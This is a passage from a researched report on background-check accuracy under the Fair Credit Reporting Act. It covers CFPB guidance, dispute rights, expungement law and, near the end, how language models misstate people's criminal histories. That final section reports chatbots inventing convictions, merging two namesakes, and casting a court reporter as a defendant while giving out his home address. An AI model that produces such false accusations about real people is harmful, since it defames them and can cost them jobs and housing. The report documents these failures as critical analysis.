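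The CFPB also weighed the risk of a wrong match against the effort of preventing one. A name-only search will tend to attach strangers' records to Hispanic applicants more often than to non-Hispanic white applicants, because Hispanic applicants' surnames are less varied. In the 2010 census, 26 surnames covered a quarter of Hispanic respondents, while it took 319 to cover a quarter of non-Hispanic white respondents. The CFPB thought it relatively easy for a company to check another identifier or leave the record out.

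The CFPB also considered sources that contain only names. A company that uses one must find more identifying information elsewhere before it puts the record in someone's report. This is stricter than *Erickson*, where a clear label was enough for an informed user. Going beyond names may still not be enough, because the CFPB warned that the Act may often require several additional details.

In January 2024 the CFPB published a second opinion, on background screening, in the Federal Register (2024). It covered the errors that remain after a company has found the right person:

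- A company needs procedures to stop the same conviction or eviction from appearing twice. It should present the stages of a case, such as an arrest and the conviction that followed, together as one case.
- If it reports an arrest, charge or eviction filing, it must check for an available disposition and include it.
- It must have procedures to keep out sealed and expunged records, for example by gathering fresh data for each report or asking courts for lists of expunged cases.

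These duties all require reasonable procedures, so a single duplicate entry doesn't automatically break the law. The duty to include dispositions covers only those that exist and that the company can find, so it can't fill the gaps in the state files.

The opinion also interpreted the Act's time limit on reporting old negative information, which is generally seven years for anything other than convictions. The CFPB, following the Ninth Circuit's 2019 decision in *Moran v. The Screening Pros*, said that the period starts with the charge. Some companies had been counting from the date a court dismissed the case. If prosecutors charged someone in 2015 and a judge dismissed the case in 2019, the case could appear on reports until 2026 by those companies' count, but only until 2022 by the CFPB's, because even reporting the dismissal would reveal the old charge.

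### What changed when the CFPB withdrew its opinions

The CFPB withdrew both opinions on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, and gave reasons that apply to all of them (Federal Register, 2025). The agency now wants to issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. It is also cutting back enforcement, so it has less use for guidance, and it does not think anyone relied on these documents enough to justify keeping them. The agency said that many guidance documents had gone beyond the statutes they interpreted, but it did not identify a mistake in either opinion on background reports. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" while it reviews each document.

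The withdrawal most immediately affects the CFPB, which decided not to enforce or rely on the guidance during the review. A background-check company that still matches by name alone has less reason to fear the agency than it did in 2024.

The absence of the two opinions may also affect damages. The 2024 opinion said, citing *Safeco*, that a violation is willful when it is inconsistent with "authoritative guidance" from an agency. That somewhat overstates *Safeco*, which asked whether the company's reading of the law was objectively unreasonable and treated the absence of guidance as one reason for excusing it. But clear guidance does make an odd reading harder to defend. Without the two opinions, a company sued over its recent conduct has a better argument that nobody had warned it. That argument should be weak for name-only matching, which the Third Circuit rejected in 2010. When the CFPB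 issued the 2021 opinion, its director called it "not a novel interpretation" in the *Statement Regarding the Advisory Opinion to Curb False Identity Matching*. The argument may be stronger for duplicates, where the 2024 opinion relied mainly on the agencies' own enforcement cases.

Withdrawing the opinions did not change the statute or the court decisions. NCLC (2025), the advocacy group where Nelson works, argues that the opinions' reasoning is as persuasive as before and that courts can still use it. NCLC represents the consumer side, but its argument has some precedent, since courts still occasionally cite the FTC's old staff commentary on the Act, which the FTC withdrew in 2011. NCLC also points out that a future director could restore the opinions as easily as the current leadership withdrew them.

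Kuehn, Nicholls and Sarvadi (2026) write in *Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulatory Update* that the CFPB withdrew almost all of its guidance on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but not its 2022 opinion on "facially false data". In that opinion, the CFPB interprets section 1681e(b) to require internal checks for information that cannot be true, such as entries that contradict each other.

State officials and the FTC can still enforce the Act. The FTC can seek civil penalties for knowing violations that form a pattern. The U.S. Code caps these penalties at $2,500 per violation before adjustments for inflation. But with the CFPB doing less, enforcement depends more on private lawsuits. For these to succeed, someone has to learn that a report was wrong and, if they sue in federal court, show that it injured them.

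## How does a person dispute a wrong background report, and does it work?

Suppose the Virginia woman applies for a warehouse job, and the employer buys a report that lists her dropped burglary charge as pending. The Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles her to see the report and challenge it. But the employer does not have to hold the job open while the background-check company investigates.

### What the employer or landlord must tell her

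Before ordering the report, the employer must tell her in a separate written document that it may get one, and she must agree in writing. If the employer then intends to reject her even partly because of the report, section 1681b of the U.S. Code, *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*, requires it to first give her a copy and a description of her rights. The Act sets no minimum wait between this step, which lawyers call the pre-adverse-action notice, and the rejection. Trucking companies and some other transport employers that have dealt with an applicant only by mail, phone or computer may reject the applicant first and send a notice within three business days.

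The employer has to send a copy of the report it actually used. SHRM describes a case in which an employer rejected an applicant named Wright and said it had already sent him an earlier report with the same criminal history. The judge left the dispute to a jury because Wright could not contest everything in the final report. According to SHRM, the Eighth Circuit held that the Act lets applicants dispute errors but gives them no right to explain an accurate conviction before losing an offer.

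A landlord or anyone else who turns a person down because of a report must send them a notice afterwards. The notice names the company that supplied the report and explains the right to dispute it and to get a free copy within 60 days. Landlords don't have to send a notice before they decide, so a renter may first hear of an error after losing the apartment. The U.S. Code bars private lawsuits over a failure to send the later notice, so only the government can take action against a landlord who never sends one.

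### Seeing the file

Section 1681g of the U.S. Code, *Disclosures to consumers*, lets a person ask a background-check company for everything in their file except risk scores. The company must also name its sources and everyone who obtained a report on the person for employment in the past two years or for any other purpose in the past year.

The sources matter because the company may have bought the entry from a vendor that also sells it to others. A person who knows only about the courthouse could get one company's copy fixed while the vendor keeps selling the mistake. In January 2024 the CFPB said that companies must name both the original source and any vendor in between, but it withdrew that opinion in 2025 along with most of its other guidance on the Act. The FTC warns companies that unreasonably obstructing these rights is itself a violation.

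### The dispute and the 30-day check

When a person tells a background check company that an item in their report is inaccurate or incomplete, the company must reinvestigate for free under section 1681i of the U.S. Code, *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*. The person does not have to prove the error first. TransUnion argued that they did, but a federal court found no support for that position in the statute, according to Privacy World's *Court Emphasizes That CRAs Must Reinvestigate Disputed Inquiries* (2020).

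The company must consider all the relevant information the person sends. It may drop a dispute that it reasonably judges frivolous, or that lacks enough information to investigate. It then has five business days from that decision to tell the person why it dropped the dispute and what information is missing.

| What the company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Tell whoever supplied the item about the dispute | 5 business days after receiving it |
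| Finish the reinvestigation | 30 days, or up to 45 if she sends more relevant information |
| Send her the result and a revised report | 5 business days after finishing |
| Describe how it checked the item, if she asks | 15 days after her request |
| Tell her that it has put a deleted item back | 5 business days after doing so |

The company must promptly correct or delete any item that it finds to be wrong or incomplete, or that it cannot verify. The rule on unverifiable items favors the person, since a lost court file should lead to deletion. If the company keeps the item and the person still disagrees, they can add a short statement, which later reports must include or summarize.

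A background check company can restore a deleted item only if the supplier certifies that the item is complete and accurate. The company must also have reasonable procedures to keep deleted items from reappearing by accident. To follow both rules, it needs a record of what it deleted, which may require extra work if it runs a new search for every report.

The company does not automatically tell earlier recipients about a correction. If the person who disputed the report asks it to and names the recipients, it must notify those who got the report within the past two years for employment purposes, or within the past six months for any other purpose. So a renter who learns from her file that a landlord bought a false report nine months ago has no right to make the company notify him. Section 1681i also does not require an employer or landlord who receives a correction to reconsider their decision.

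Resellers, which pass on other reporting companies' data without keeping their own database, have lighter duties. A reseller has five business days to decide whether it caused the error. If it did, it must fix the report within 20 days of the dispute. If not, it forwards the dispute to the company that supplied the data.

### What counts as a reasonable check

In the leading early case, someone, possibly a member of Jennifer Cushman's household, opened three credit cards in her name while she was away at college and ran up about $2,400 in debt. When she disputed the debts, a TransUnion clerk called two of the card companies and asked whether their records showed the same name, address and Social Security number as her credit report. TransUnion kept the debts on her report because the details matched, although they would also match if a thief had used her details to open the cards. Its clerks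 earned $7.50 an hour and had to complete ten investigations an hour, so each investigation cost 75 cents in labor.

In *Cushman v. Trans Union Corp*, the trial judge ruled for TransUnion before the jury could decide. On appeal, Judge Cowen (1997) wrote for the Third Circuit that a reinvestigation must be more than "merely parroting information received from other sources". Whether a company must look beyond its original source depends on whether it has reason to think the source unreliable, and on how the cost of checking compares with the harm an error could do. A jury could decide that the 75 cents TransUnion spent on checking was too little.

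Cowen took this test from *Henson*, an earlier case in which a court's docket wrongly showed a judgment against someone. The Seventh Circuit reasoned there that a company may rely on court records at first, because double-checking every entry would cost too much. After a dispute, the company has only one entry to check, so relying on the court record may no longer be reasonable.

Two rulings from June 2026 show how much depends on whether the person disputes the report. In one, Austin Fraase's background report included his twin brother's speeding conviction. The company had searched North Dakota's court website by full name and birth date, according to Orrick's *Eighth Circuit affirms consumer reporting agency’s reliance on court website as reasonable* (2026). The twins shared a birth date, and the docket listed Fraase's name as his brother's alias. According to Foley & Lardner's *Eighth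 Circuit Affirms That Consumer Reporting Agencies May Reasonably Rely on Official*, the company mailed Fraase notices of his right to dispute the report, but he never did. He sued over the company's procedures and lost.

A Michigan jury convicted Kobeay Swafford of murder in 2007, but the state's supreme court ordered the charges dismissed two years later, and several state databases never recorded the dismissal. When he tried to move his federal housing voucher to Evansville, Indiana, in 2023, the screening company RentGrow reported that he was serving a life sentence, according to Berkman (2026), in *Judge revives FCRA claim over false tenant screening report*. Swafford disputed the report and sent RentGrow certified copies of the dismissal orders and an order for his release. RentGrow left the report unchanged after it forwarded the dispute to its vendor, rechecked the trial court's docket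 and called the county clerk, who wrongly said that the case had not been dismissed.

Judge Patti Saris ruled that RentGrow's first report met the standard for reasonable procedures, because an analyst had checked the vendor's data against two official databases. But she let a jury decide whether the reinvestigation was reasonable. RentGrow had apparently never looked for an appeal, even though a man serving life in prison would not normally apply for an apartment. RentGrow made more effort than TransUnion did for Cushman, but it kept consulting sources with the same omission, while the document that could have settled the matter was in Swafford's email.

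In March 2024 RentGrow sent the same convictions to an apartment complex in Tennessee, which turned him down. This time RentGrow seems to have repeated the vendor's data without checking it, so Saris also let a claim over that report go to trial, according to Mass. Lawyers Weekly's *Consumer protection* (2026). She rejected his claims that RentGrow had acted willfully, which rules out punitive damages under the Act.

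Other recent decisions favor companies. In *Ward v. National Credit Systems, Inc*, Judge Tymkovich (2026) wrote for the Tenth Circuit in July that an error counts only if it is "objectively and readily verifiable". Robbin Ward's daughter had rented an apartment in his name, and a debt collector pursued him for the unpaid rent. Ward said an unknown thief had stolen his identity. The court threw out his $500,000 verdict because the collector could have cleared him only by taking his word that he was not involved.

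*Ward* is about a business that supplies data to reporting companies. But according to Sarvadi's *Reasonable Reinvestigation, Not Legal Adjudication* (2026), an article republished by the law firm that defended RentGrow, the Fifth Circuit applied the same limit to reporting companies' own reinvestigations in 2025. The Second Circuit (2025) reached a similar result in another family dispute over a credit account, because no reasonable investigation would have led the lender to a different conclusion. These rulings are in some tension with *Cushman*, which left a similar question to the jury. One difference is that a handwriting comparison eventually exposed the fraud against Cushman, while Ward had mostly his own version of events.

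The newer test should do little harm to most disputes about legal histories, because a birth date, court order or docket entry can usually show that a record belongs to someone else or that a judge dismissed the case. The test could seriously hinder someone who says that a stranger gave police her name during an arrest, if no fingerprints or photographs are available to support her. Details help in any case, and Sarvadi cites a 2026 Eighth Circuit decision that a vague complaint may justify a more limited investigation.

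### How disputes turn out

Most of the disputes counted in the First Advantage and sex-offender lawsuits changed the report. Those counts don't show how many people still got the job or apartment.

A correction can arrive too late even when the background-check company meets every deadline. An employer can send the pre-adverse-action notice and lawfully hire someone else well before the company's 30 days to investigate a dispute are over. David Smith still got his job, but he started six weeks late, after LexisNexis corrected his report. Swafford got quicker results by explaining his situation directly to the Evansville housing authority, which reversed its decision. In Tennessee, he had to live in transitional veterans' housing for months before the housing complex reversed its decision.

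Some companies barely investigate disputes. Tamia Cornelius drove full-time for Uber in Alaska, where she had earned about $7,000 a month in the tourist season. In May 2024, SambaSafety told Uber that her license was "Withdrawn", although only her separate commercial license was inactive. Uber suspended her. She sent SambaSafety updated state records, and it replied that she had not given enough information. When she tried again, it said it was not permitted to rerun the check.

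In February 2026 a jury awarded an Uber driver $680,000, according to Chakraborty's *Uber Driver Wins $680K Over False License Status Report*. The award was $440,000 for the mishandled disputes and $240,000 for the original reports. The $240,000 includes $200,000 in punitive damages, which look vulnerable to being overturned because the jury found that SambaSafety had only been negligent in preparing the reports.

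The evidence on repeated errors consists of individual cases. For example, one of Jamie Gullen's clients had a brother's record come back a month after the company removed it. These cases show that corrected errors can return, but not how often they do.

Screening companies defend their accuracy by pointing out that few people dispute their reports. First Advantage, for example, revised 0.4 percent of its reports. But that figure is roughly the share of reports with errors multiplied by the share of those errors that people successfully dispute. If people successfully disputed every error, about 0.4 percent of reports were wrong. If they successfully disputed half, the error rate was about 0.8 percent, and if they successfully disputed one in ten, it was about 4 percent. Nobody can tell which rate is right without knowing what share of errors people successfully dispute.

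Low dispute rates are poor evidence that reports are accurate, especially for housing, because people can dispute a report only if they know about it. When the CFPB and FTC asked for experiences with tenant screening in 2023, they received more than 600 comments, mostly from renters. The CFPB lists missing notices and errors that were hard to correct among the problems they described, which is consistent with weak enforcement of the landlord's duty to give notice. The industry is right that people who lose a job over a false conviction have a strong reason to complain, so serious errors are probably disputed more often than trivial ones.

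### What a right to dispute depends on

The dispute process in section 1681i depends on a stable file. A person disputes a particular item, and the company can correct it once and keep it corrected. That process is much harder to apply to a language model, which may word its answer differently each time and has no entry to delete.

A dispute also depends on someone telling the person that a report was made. The reporting company usually deals with the employer or landlord, who has the least to gain from a dispute, so the Act has to require that notice.

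A dispute requires a source to check the item against, preferably one that does not share the error. For Swafford, that was the Michigan Supreme Court's order. The trial court's docket was also official, but rechecking it only reproduced the mistake.

Finally, the company needs a list of recipients to send corrections to. Background-check companies sell reports to identified customers, and section 1681g requires them to be able to name those customers. But they can't send a correction to someone who read a forwarded copy.

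## When is a true record misleading, or not to be repeated?

Most of the disputes described so far concerned records that were false or belonged to someone else. People also object to true statements, either because the statement leaves out how the case ended or because the state has since closed the record. Their chances of winning depend on who made the statement. In a defamation case, the court asks whether the statement was true or substantially true. Background-check companies must meet a stricter standard under the FCRA.

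### An arrest without its dismissal

In August 2010, Connecticut police who suspected a drug ring searched Lorraine Martin's house, found marijuana and scales, and arrested her and her two sons. Local news sites reported the arrests. More than a year later the state dropped her case, and Connecticut's erasure law then treated her as never having been arrested. The publishers refused to take the stories down, so she sued.

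In *Martin v. Hearst Corporation* (2015), Martin argued that the stories misled readers by omitting that prosecutors had dropped the charges. The Second Circuit accepted that a true statement can defame someone through what it omits. Its example was a Tennessee newspaper story about a woman who found her husband at another woman's home and shot at them both. The story left out that the other woman's husband and several neighbors were there too, and that the shooting was an accident, so readers would infer an affair. The court found nothing comparable in Martin's case, because reasonable readers know that some people who are arrested are innocent and that prosecutors drop some charges.

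A literal-truth standard therefore permits "police arrested Martin on drug charges in 2010" with nothing added. The court assumes that a reasonable reader is rather generous, but earlier in the same opinion it acknowledged that employers and landlords might reject people over an arrest without distinguishing it from a conviction.

A completeness standard requires a report of an arrest to include its outcome. In a 2024 Federal Register opinion that it has since withdrawn, the CFPB called it "misleading and inaccurate" to report an arrest without the dismissal that followed. This conflicts with *Martin* less than it seems to, because the news stories in that case were complete when the sites published them, whereas a background report is a new statement about what someone's record shows now.

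In *G.D. v. Bernard Kenny and The Hudson County Democratic Organization, Inc.* (2011), the New Jersey Supreme Court drew a similar distinction. It said that someone who publicizes a charge, knowing but not mentioning that it proved baseless, might give the false impression of a conviction. It cited a libel judgment against people who in 1977 recirculated a 1954 article about civil complaints without mentioning that the complaints had been dismissed. An AI answer is more like the recirculated article than one left in an archive, because the system writes it when someone asks.

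### A conviction that a court later overturned

"A Michigan jury convicted Kobeay Swafford of murder in 2007" remains true despite the later dismissal, but "Swafford is a convicted murderer" is false because it describes his status today. A literal-truth standard allows a summary to include the first sentence alone, while a completeness standard requires the summary to mention the reversal too.

Leaving out a reversal is worse than leaving out a dismissal. Readers may know that many arrests lead nowhere, but they have little reason to suspect that a jury's verdict no longer stands. *Martin*'s reasoning is therefore much less help to someone who reports the verdict but not the reversal.

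A more complete summary can also do harm. Almost every state lets survivors of human trafficking ask a court to cancel convictions that resulted from it, according to the *2025 Annual Report* (2026) from CCRC, a group that tracks such laws. A summary that gives both the conviction and the reason a court canceled it reveals to strangers that the person was trafficked.

### An expunged offense

Adding the outcome usually keeps a record of an arrest or conviction from being misleading. This doesn't work for an expunged offense, because saying "a court later expunged it" still reveals the offense whose record the court closed. Many expunged convictions were also sound, so there is no better outcome to add, and the system can only choose whether to mention the offense.

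G.D., as the New Jersey courts called him, received a five-year prison sentence in 1993 for possessing cocaine with intent to distribute. A judge expunged the conviction in 2006. The next year, opponents of a state senate candidate mailed thousands of flyers attacking the candidate for once employing G.D. as a part-time aide. One flyer called G.D. a drug dealer who went to jail for five years for selling cocaine near a public school. G.D. sued, arguing that the flyers were false because the conviction no longer legally existed.

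The New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that expungement "does not transmute a once-true fact into a falsehood". Expungement restricts what certain government agencies may release and lets the person deny the conviction in most settings, but other people may still tell the truth about it. The court also rejected G.D.'s privacy claims, since the conviction had been public for thirteen years. The conviction was still on the state prison department's website because the expungement order, which G.D.'s side had drafted, did not name that department.

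In such cases, a statement can count as true without being literally accurate in every detail. The court found the flyer substantially accurate even though G.D. may have served less than five years and was not convicted of selling drugs near a school. One reason was that he had not directly denied that the offense happened near a school.

Martin lost on the same point. The Second Circuit called her status as someone never arrested a legal fiction, which binds courts and police but does not change what happened in 2010. Law professor Eric Goldman's blog post *Reports on Expunged Arrest Can't Be Erased From the Internet* notes that the decision rested on the limited scope of Connecticut's statute and never discussed the First Amendment. Goldman argued that a state would violate the First Amendment if it tried to extend erasure to publishers.

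New Jersey law makes it a minor offense to reveal a record while knowing that a court has expunged it. The court in *G.D.* read the law as not covering people who had learned of a conviction lawfully, because a broader reading would probably violate free speech rights. The law still applies to government employees who keep the records.

The CFPB's 2024 opinion, since withdrawn, reached nearly the opposite result for background reports. The CFPB considered an expunged or sealed conviction misleading in such a report because no public record of it remains. The difference makes sense if a background report is a claim about what the public record contains today, and a flyer or news story is a claim about the past. The FTC had applied a similar idea in 2012, when it accused HireRight, an employment screening company, of failing to take reasonable steps to reflect expungements, so that some employers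 received convictions that had been expunged.

These questions affect more people as states close records automatically. By November 2026, fourteen states and Washington, D.C. had "clean slate" laws, starting with Pennsylvania in 2018. Under the criteria in the Clean Slate Initiative's *State Campaigns*, a clean slate law must seal eligible records without a petition and cover both arrests and misdemeanors. The group recommends including at least one felony but doesn't require it. Using a broader definition, Chien (2025) says in *Clean Slate, Dirty Data* that around half of states must automatically suppress some records.

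The laws differ greatly in what they cover. Illinois already had a broad sealing statute, and the law its governor signed in January 2026 will make sealing automatic by 2029. Missouri's law covers only drug possession and paraphernalia convictions, according to the Clean Slate Initiative's *The Show-Me State Showed Us How It's Done* (2026). *Kehoe signs 19 bills into Missouri law* (2026), a report by the local public radio station KRCU, describes it more broadly, as covering some misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies. The Clean Slate Initiative, a campaign group that helped pass the bill, is probably right about the details.

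### A true but very old record

A literal-truth standard sets no time limit on repeating a record, because "she was convicted of theft in 1991" will be as true in 2051 as it is now. A completeness standard requires at least the date, since "she has a theft conviction" could refer to a conviction from last month. The FCRA goes further and bars background-check companies from reporting some old items at all (15 U.S.C. § 1681c).

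| Item | How long a company may report it |
|---|---|
| Arrests, civil suits and civil judgments | 7 years from the date of entry, or until the statute of limitations expires if that is later |
| Other negative items, such as charges that ended without a conviction | 7 years |
| Bankruptcies | 10 years |
| Criminal convictions | No limit |

Oddly, the limits mean that a company may report a conviction from 1991 but not the arrest that led to it. Companies must leave the Virginia woman's dropped burglary charge out of background reports after seven years. Federal law would let them report her trespassing conviction forever, and only Virginia's sealing law removes it.

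Until 1998, companies also had to drop convictions seven years after the disposition, release or parole. Congress removed that limit two decades before Pennsylvania began sealing convictions automatically, so federal and state law have moved in opposite directions.

None of the limits in the table apply to reports for jobs that pay $75,000 or more, or for loans and life insurance policies of $150,000 or more. Congress last raised these amounts in 1996, when $75,000 was worth roughly twice what it is now, so inflation has steadily increased the number of applicants whose old arrests can be reported. Reports for rental housing have no such exception.

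### The case against closing records

Governor Janet Mills of Maine vetoed an automatic sealing bill in April 2026, and the legislature failed to override her. She wrote in her veto letter (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026) that a conviction is the work of all three branches of government, and that the public should be able to examine it unless there is a compelling reason for secrecy. She also cited a 1989 First Circuit decision, *Globe Newspaper Co. v. Pokaski*, as strongly suggesting that a state cannot seal whole categories of records without considering each case.

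That objection is about access to court files, while *G.D.* was about speech by people who already knew, so accepting one argument doesn't require accepting the other. The First Circuit's decisions also bind federal courts only in Maine, Massachusetts, New Hampshire, Rhode Island and Puerto Rico, none of which is among the fourteen clean slate states.

Mills also objected on grounds of public safety and cost. The bill excluded many offenses from sealing but, apparently by oversight, not domestic violence assault. It would have required court staff to review decades of files, often by hand, at more than $1 million a year. She preferred to let people apply for sealing. The oversight is specific to this bill, but it shows how a drafting error in an automatic sealing law can hide thousands of records.

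Journalists and historians also worry that if an accurate arrest story became defamatory once prosecutors dropped the case, newspapers would have to delete evidence that police had arrested someone the state could not or would not convict. Eric Goldman's blog argues that this would make it harder to monitor the government, and extends the argument to the "right to be forgotten", the European rule that lets people have some information about themselves erased. The argument is strong for archives but weaker for a report or an AI answer about one private person, because a landlord is unlikely to use either to monitor the police.

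### The case for closing them

The main empirical argument is that old convictions become poor predictors of reoffending. Blumstein and Nakamura (2009), in *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, found that people with a record become less likely to reoffend the longer they stay "clean", until they pose no greater risk than others of the same age. Their article for the National Institute of Justice adds that most detected reoffending happens within three years of an arrest. Bushway, Vegetabile and colleagues (2022), in *Providing Another Chance*, concluded that a past record eventually stops predicting new convictions, and that most background checks do not adequately account for this.

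Part of the decline occurs because people who are going to reoffend tend to do so early and leave the "clean" group. The argument still holds for an employer, who only needs to know the risk posed by an applicant with ten clean years. But these are averages. RAND's *Resetting the Record* (2024), a guide to the research, calls time since the last conviction the most reliable single predictor, and notes that age and the number of convictions also matter.

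The research supports waiting before sealing a conviction, and Virginia's seven-year wait fits it better than Missouri's one-year wait for eligible misdemeanors. One year is well within the period when most reoffending happens, though sealing a drug paraphernalia conviction too early does fairly little harm. The case for sealing dismissed charges doesn't depend on reoffending, because the state never proved that the person did anything.

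*New York's Clean Slate Act* (Grawert and Stroud, 2025) reports that people with conviction records also tend to earn 16 to 52 percent less than their peers. The record itself probably doesn't cause all of that gap. The paper also notes that few New Yorkers used the state's older system, which required applying to a court. That low use is the main reason for automatic sealing and a fair reply to Mills's preference for applications.

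The other argument is about who decides whether a record stays open. The privacy group EPIC argued in a brief supporting G.D. that "expungement reflects a judicial determination of fairness that should be respected", whatever technology makes possible (EPIC, *G.D. v. Kenny*). Automatic sealing changes this argument somewhat because no judge considers the individual, but a legislature has still weighed the public's interest in the record against the person's and decided to close it. A company that keeps supplying the record to landlords undoes that decision, even if the record is accurate.

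Free speech law limits what a state can punish, but it doesn't require anyone to repeat a conviction, so it doesn't determine whether a company that summarizes people's legal histories should repeat one.

### When a language model has the old version

Suppose a model was trained on a copy of the Virginia woman's court docket, and Virginia later sealed her conviction. The model may still be able to state that a court convicted her of trespassing, which remains true, but it has no basis for saying that she has a criminal record today.

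The court in *G.D.* reasoned that expungement "cannot banish memories", and a model trained on reports of a conviction before its expungement is in some ways like a neighbor who remembers the case. But a chatbot can tell anyone who types the name, which is far more people than a neighbor would tell. The court also observed that New Jersey passed its expungement law when records may have sat in the "practical obscurity" of a file room.

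A date and a warning that the case may have changed would help with a dismissed charge or an overturned conviction, but not with a sealed conviction, because the answer still discloses it. A model working from memory also can't identify which convictions a state has sealed. Anyone who accepts the argument for closing records should therefore want the model not to report private people's convictions generally. This would withhold many records that are still open, but a user with a legitimate need could request them from the court.

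If an AI system refuses to answer only when it knows of a sealing order, a landlord could learn to infer from the refusal that a sealed record exists. New Jersey's agencies avoid this by replying that there is no record. An AI system can't honestly say that, but it can give the same refusal whether or not a record exists.

A system that retrieves the old newspaper story about the Virginia woman's burglary arrest also needs the court file, which shows that the prosecutor dropped the charge. If the state has sealed that file, a search of the court's website finds nothing, and the most damaging version of events may be the only one the system can find. It can label the story as old and limited to the arrest, but it can't supply the outcome. Its answer can at least change if the newspaper updates or removes the story.

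Who the question is about also matters. In an Oregon case that the New Jersey Supreme Court relied on, a newspaper reported a political candidate's expunged embezzlement conviction. The candidate was entitled to deny the conviction, but the newspaper did not have to pretend it had never happened. A voter who asks an AI system about that candidate has a good claim to a summary of the newspaper's story, while a landlord who asks about a tenant's sealed trespassing conviction has a much weaker claim to an answer.

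## How do language models get people's legal histories wrong, and how often?

A background-check company copies entries from files, so its errors usually begin with a bad match or an out-of-date copy. A language model can make the same errors, but because it composes new sentences about a person, it can also describe a conviction that appears in no file. No one knows how often this happens to ordinary people. Tests from 2026 measure parts of the problem, such as guessing and unsupported citations, but mostly on questions unrelated to anyone's legal history.

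### Cases that never happened

Language models are more reliable about famous people than about obscure ones. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) contrast Richard Nixon, whose misconduct ChatGPT could describe accurately, with people whose names rarely appear in the training text. They write that for such names the model may produce a "best guess", meaning a statistical association rather than a known fact.

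ChatGPT 3.5 falsely described Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, as liable for misappropriating trade secrets. He had written academic articles on trade secrets, so the model may have linked his name to the subject and then to the offense. ChatGPT 4.0 did not make the claim.

Invented accusations can be hard to spot because the model imitates the form and tone of a news report. Henderson and colleagues describe false stories that came with made-up quotations from made-up articles. A landlord with twenty applicants may not search for the articles and discover that they don't exist. The wording of the question probably matters too. "What was she convicted of?" presupposes a conviction, so the most natural continuation is to name one.

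Retrieval should reduce this kind of error, because the model can take its facts from a page. It helps much less when a search for a private person finds nothing relevant and the model answers from memory anyway. Models can also invent facts when asked about a real document. *Walters v. OpenAI*, an early libel suit over a chatbot, arose after a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit, according to Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* describes a later suit, in which the activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's AI products falsely said he had a criminal record. If he is right, the problem has continued beyond the early chatbots.

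### Two people in one answer

In July 2023, a Bing search for Jeffery Battle produced a summary of a veteran, businessman and adjunct professor. The summary continued, "However, Battle was sentenced", and described the crime of Jeffrey Leon Battle, a different man who had tried to join the Taliban shortly after the September 11 attacks. Law professor Eugene Volokh, who ran the search, wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *New Lawsuit Against Bing Based on Allegedly AI-Hallucinated Libelous Statements* that he knew of no other site that connected the two men.

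Bing's summary used a single word to join accurate statements about two different men. An ordinary page of search results would have listed the men separately, and a careful reader might have noticed that their names were spelled differently. Retrieval therefore created this error by supplying accurate pages about both men to a model that wrote about them as one person.

People often give a chatbot only a name, which in the earlier example left about 10,000 people with a record who could be wrongly matched. If one of them is notorious, most of the pages a search finds will probably be about him, and a news story may give only his age and town to tell him apart.

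Models are much better at telling apart people with the same name when they have other details about them, judging by an experiment on a very different population. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When Names Cross Scripts*, asked AI systems whether pairs of names from the historical Mongol world referred to the same person. Five of the pairs were two different people with identical names. Given only the names, five models got none of the 25 decisions right. With a description of each person from historical sources added, they got 24 right and abstained on the other.

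Names could also cause errors. In ten cases, a small model, Qwen3-8B, correctly told people apart using only their descriptions but wrongly merged them when the names were added back. Chen and Zhang used few same-name pairs, and they had already matched each description to the right person, which a web search does not do. Still, the result suggests that a chatbot given only a name has little chance of separating people who share it, and that a matching name can outweigh evidence that the people are different.

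### Witnesses and reporters who become offenders

Brian Hood once worked at Note Printing Australia, a company owned by the country's central bank and at the center of a bribery scandal. His lawyers say he raised the alarm, and prosecutors never charged him. By 2023 he was mayor of Hepburn Shire, near Melbourne. *ChatGPT falsely accused a mayor of bribery* (Prakash, 2023) reports that members of the public told him ChatGPT had named him as one of the guilty and said he had been imprisoned. UTS (2024), an Australian university, quotes ChatGPT as saying he was "involved in the payment of bribes".

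Hood threatened to sue OpenAI, and accounts differ on how the dispute ended. In The Courier's *Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant*, Hood says he gave up largely because the case would have cost tens of thousands of dollars. Panichi (2024), in *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case*, reports that Hood's lawyer called the outcome a settlement in which OpenAI agreed to remove the incorrect content. Both could be true if OpenAI removed the content and Hood then decided not to go further.

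Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, had reported on criminal trials around Tübingen. When someone asked Microsoft's Copilot who he was, it described him as a child abuser who had confessed in court, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a man who cheated widows. These were all defendants in trials he had covered, according to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*. Copilot also gave his address and telephone number and offered directions to his home. After a Bavarian data protection official contacted Microsoft, the accusations disappeared, but they returned a few days later.

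In both cases a man's name had probably appeared close to an offense in accurate text. A model can link Bernklau to an abuse trial but omit that he was there to report on it. Victims, lawyers and judges run the same risk, because their names also appear in stories about other people's crimes. Unlike in a namesake error, the articles concern the right person, so checking a birth date or middle name would not expose the mistake.

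Retrieval does little to prevent role reversal. heise online points out that supplying Bernklau's own articles as sources would not correct the faulty inference, even though a model given the right article should be able to identify who did what. Asking a publisher to correct the articles would not help either, since they contain no mistake.

### Cases without their outcomes

A summary can omit the outcome of a case even if the model makes no mistake, as with the newspaper story about the Virginia woman's burglary arrest. A model that answers from memory can also omit the outcome, especially when many more articles covered the arrest than the dismissal.

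Retrieval reduces these omissions when it finds a current court file or a later article. Otherwise, a link to a real newspaper may make an incomplete answer more persuasive.

Tests of AI search tools generally compare each sentence in an answer with the page it cites, so they score an accurate summary of an outdated arrest story as correct even if the charges were later dismissed. To detect the omission, a test would also need the court record.

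### Citations that do not support the sentence

Links to sources are the main safeguard that AI search offers, and they fail fairly often. The largest recent test is *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), which examined the summaries that Google places above its ordinary results. The researchers ran 55,393 trending searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and collected 7,583 of these summaries. They split the summaries into about 98,000 claims and had a language model compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages. Human reviewers agreed with the model on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts.

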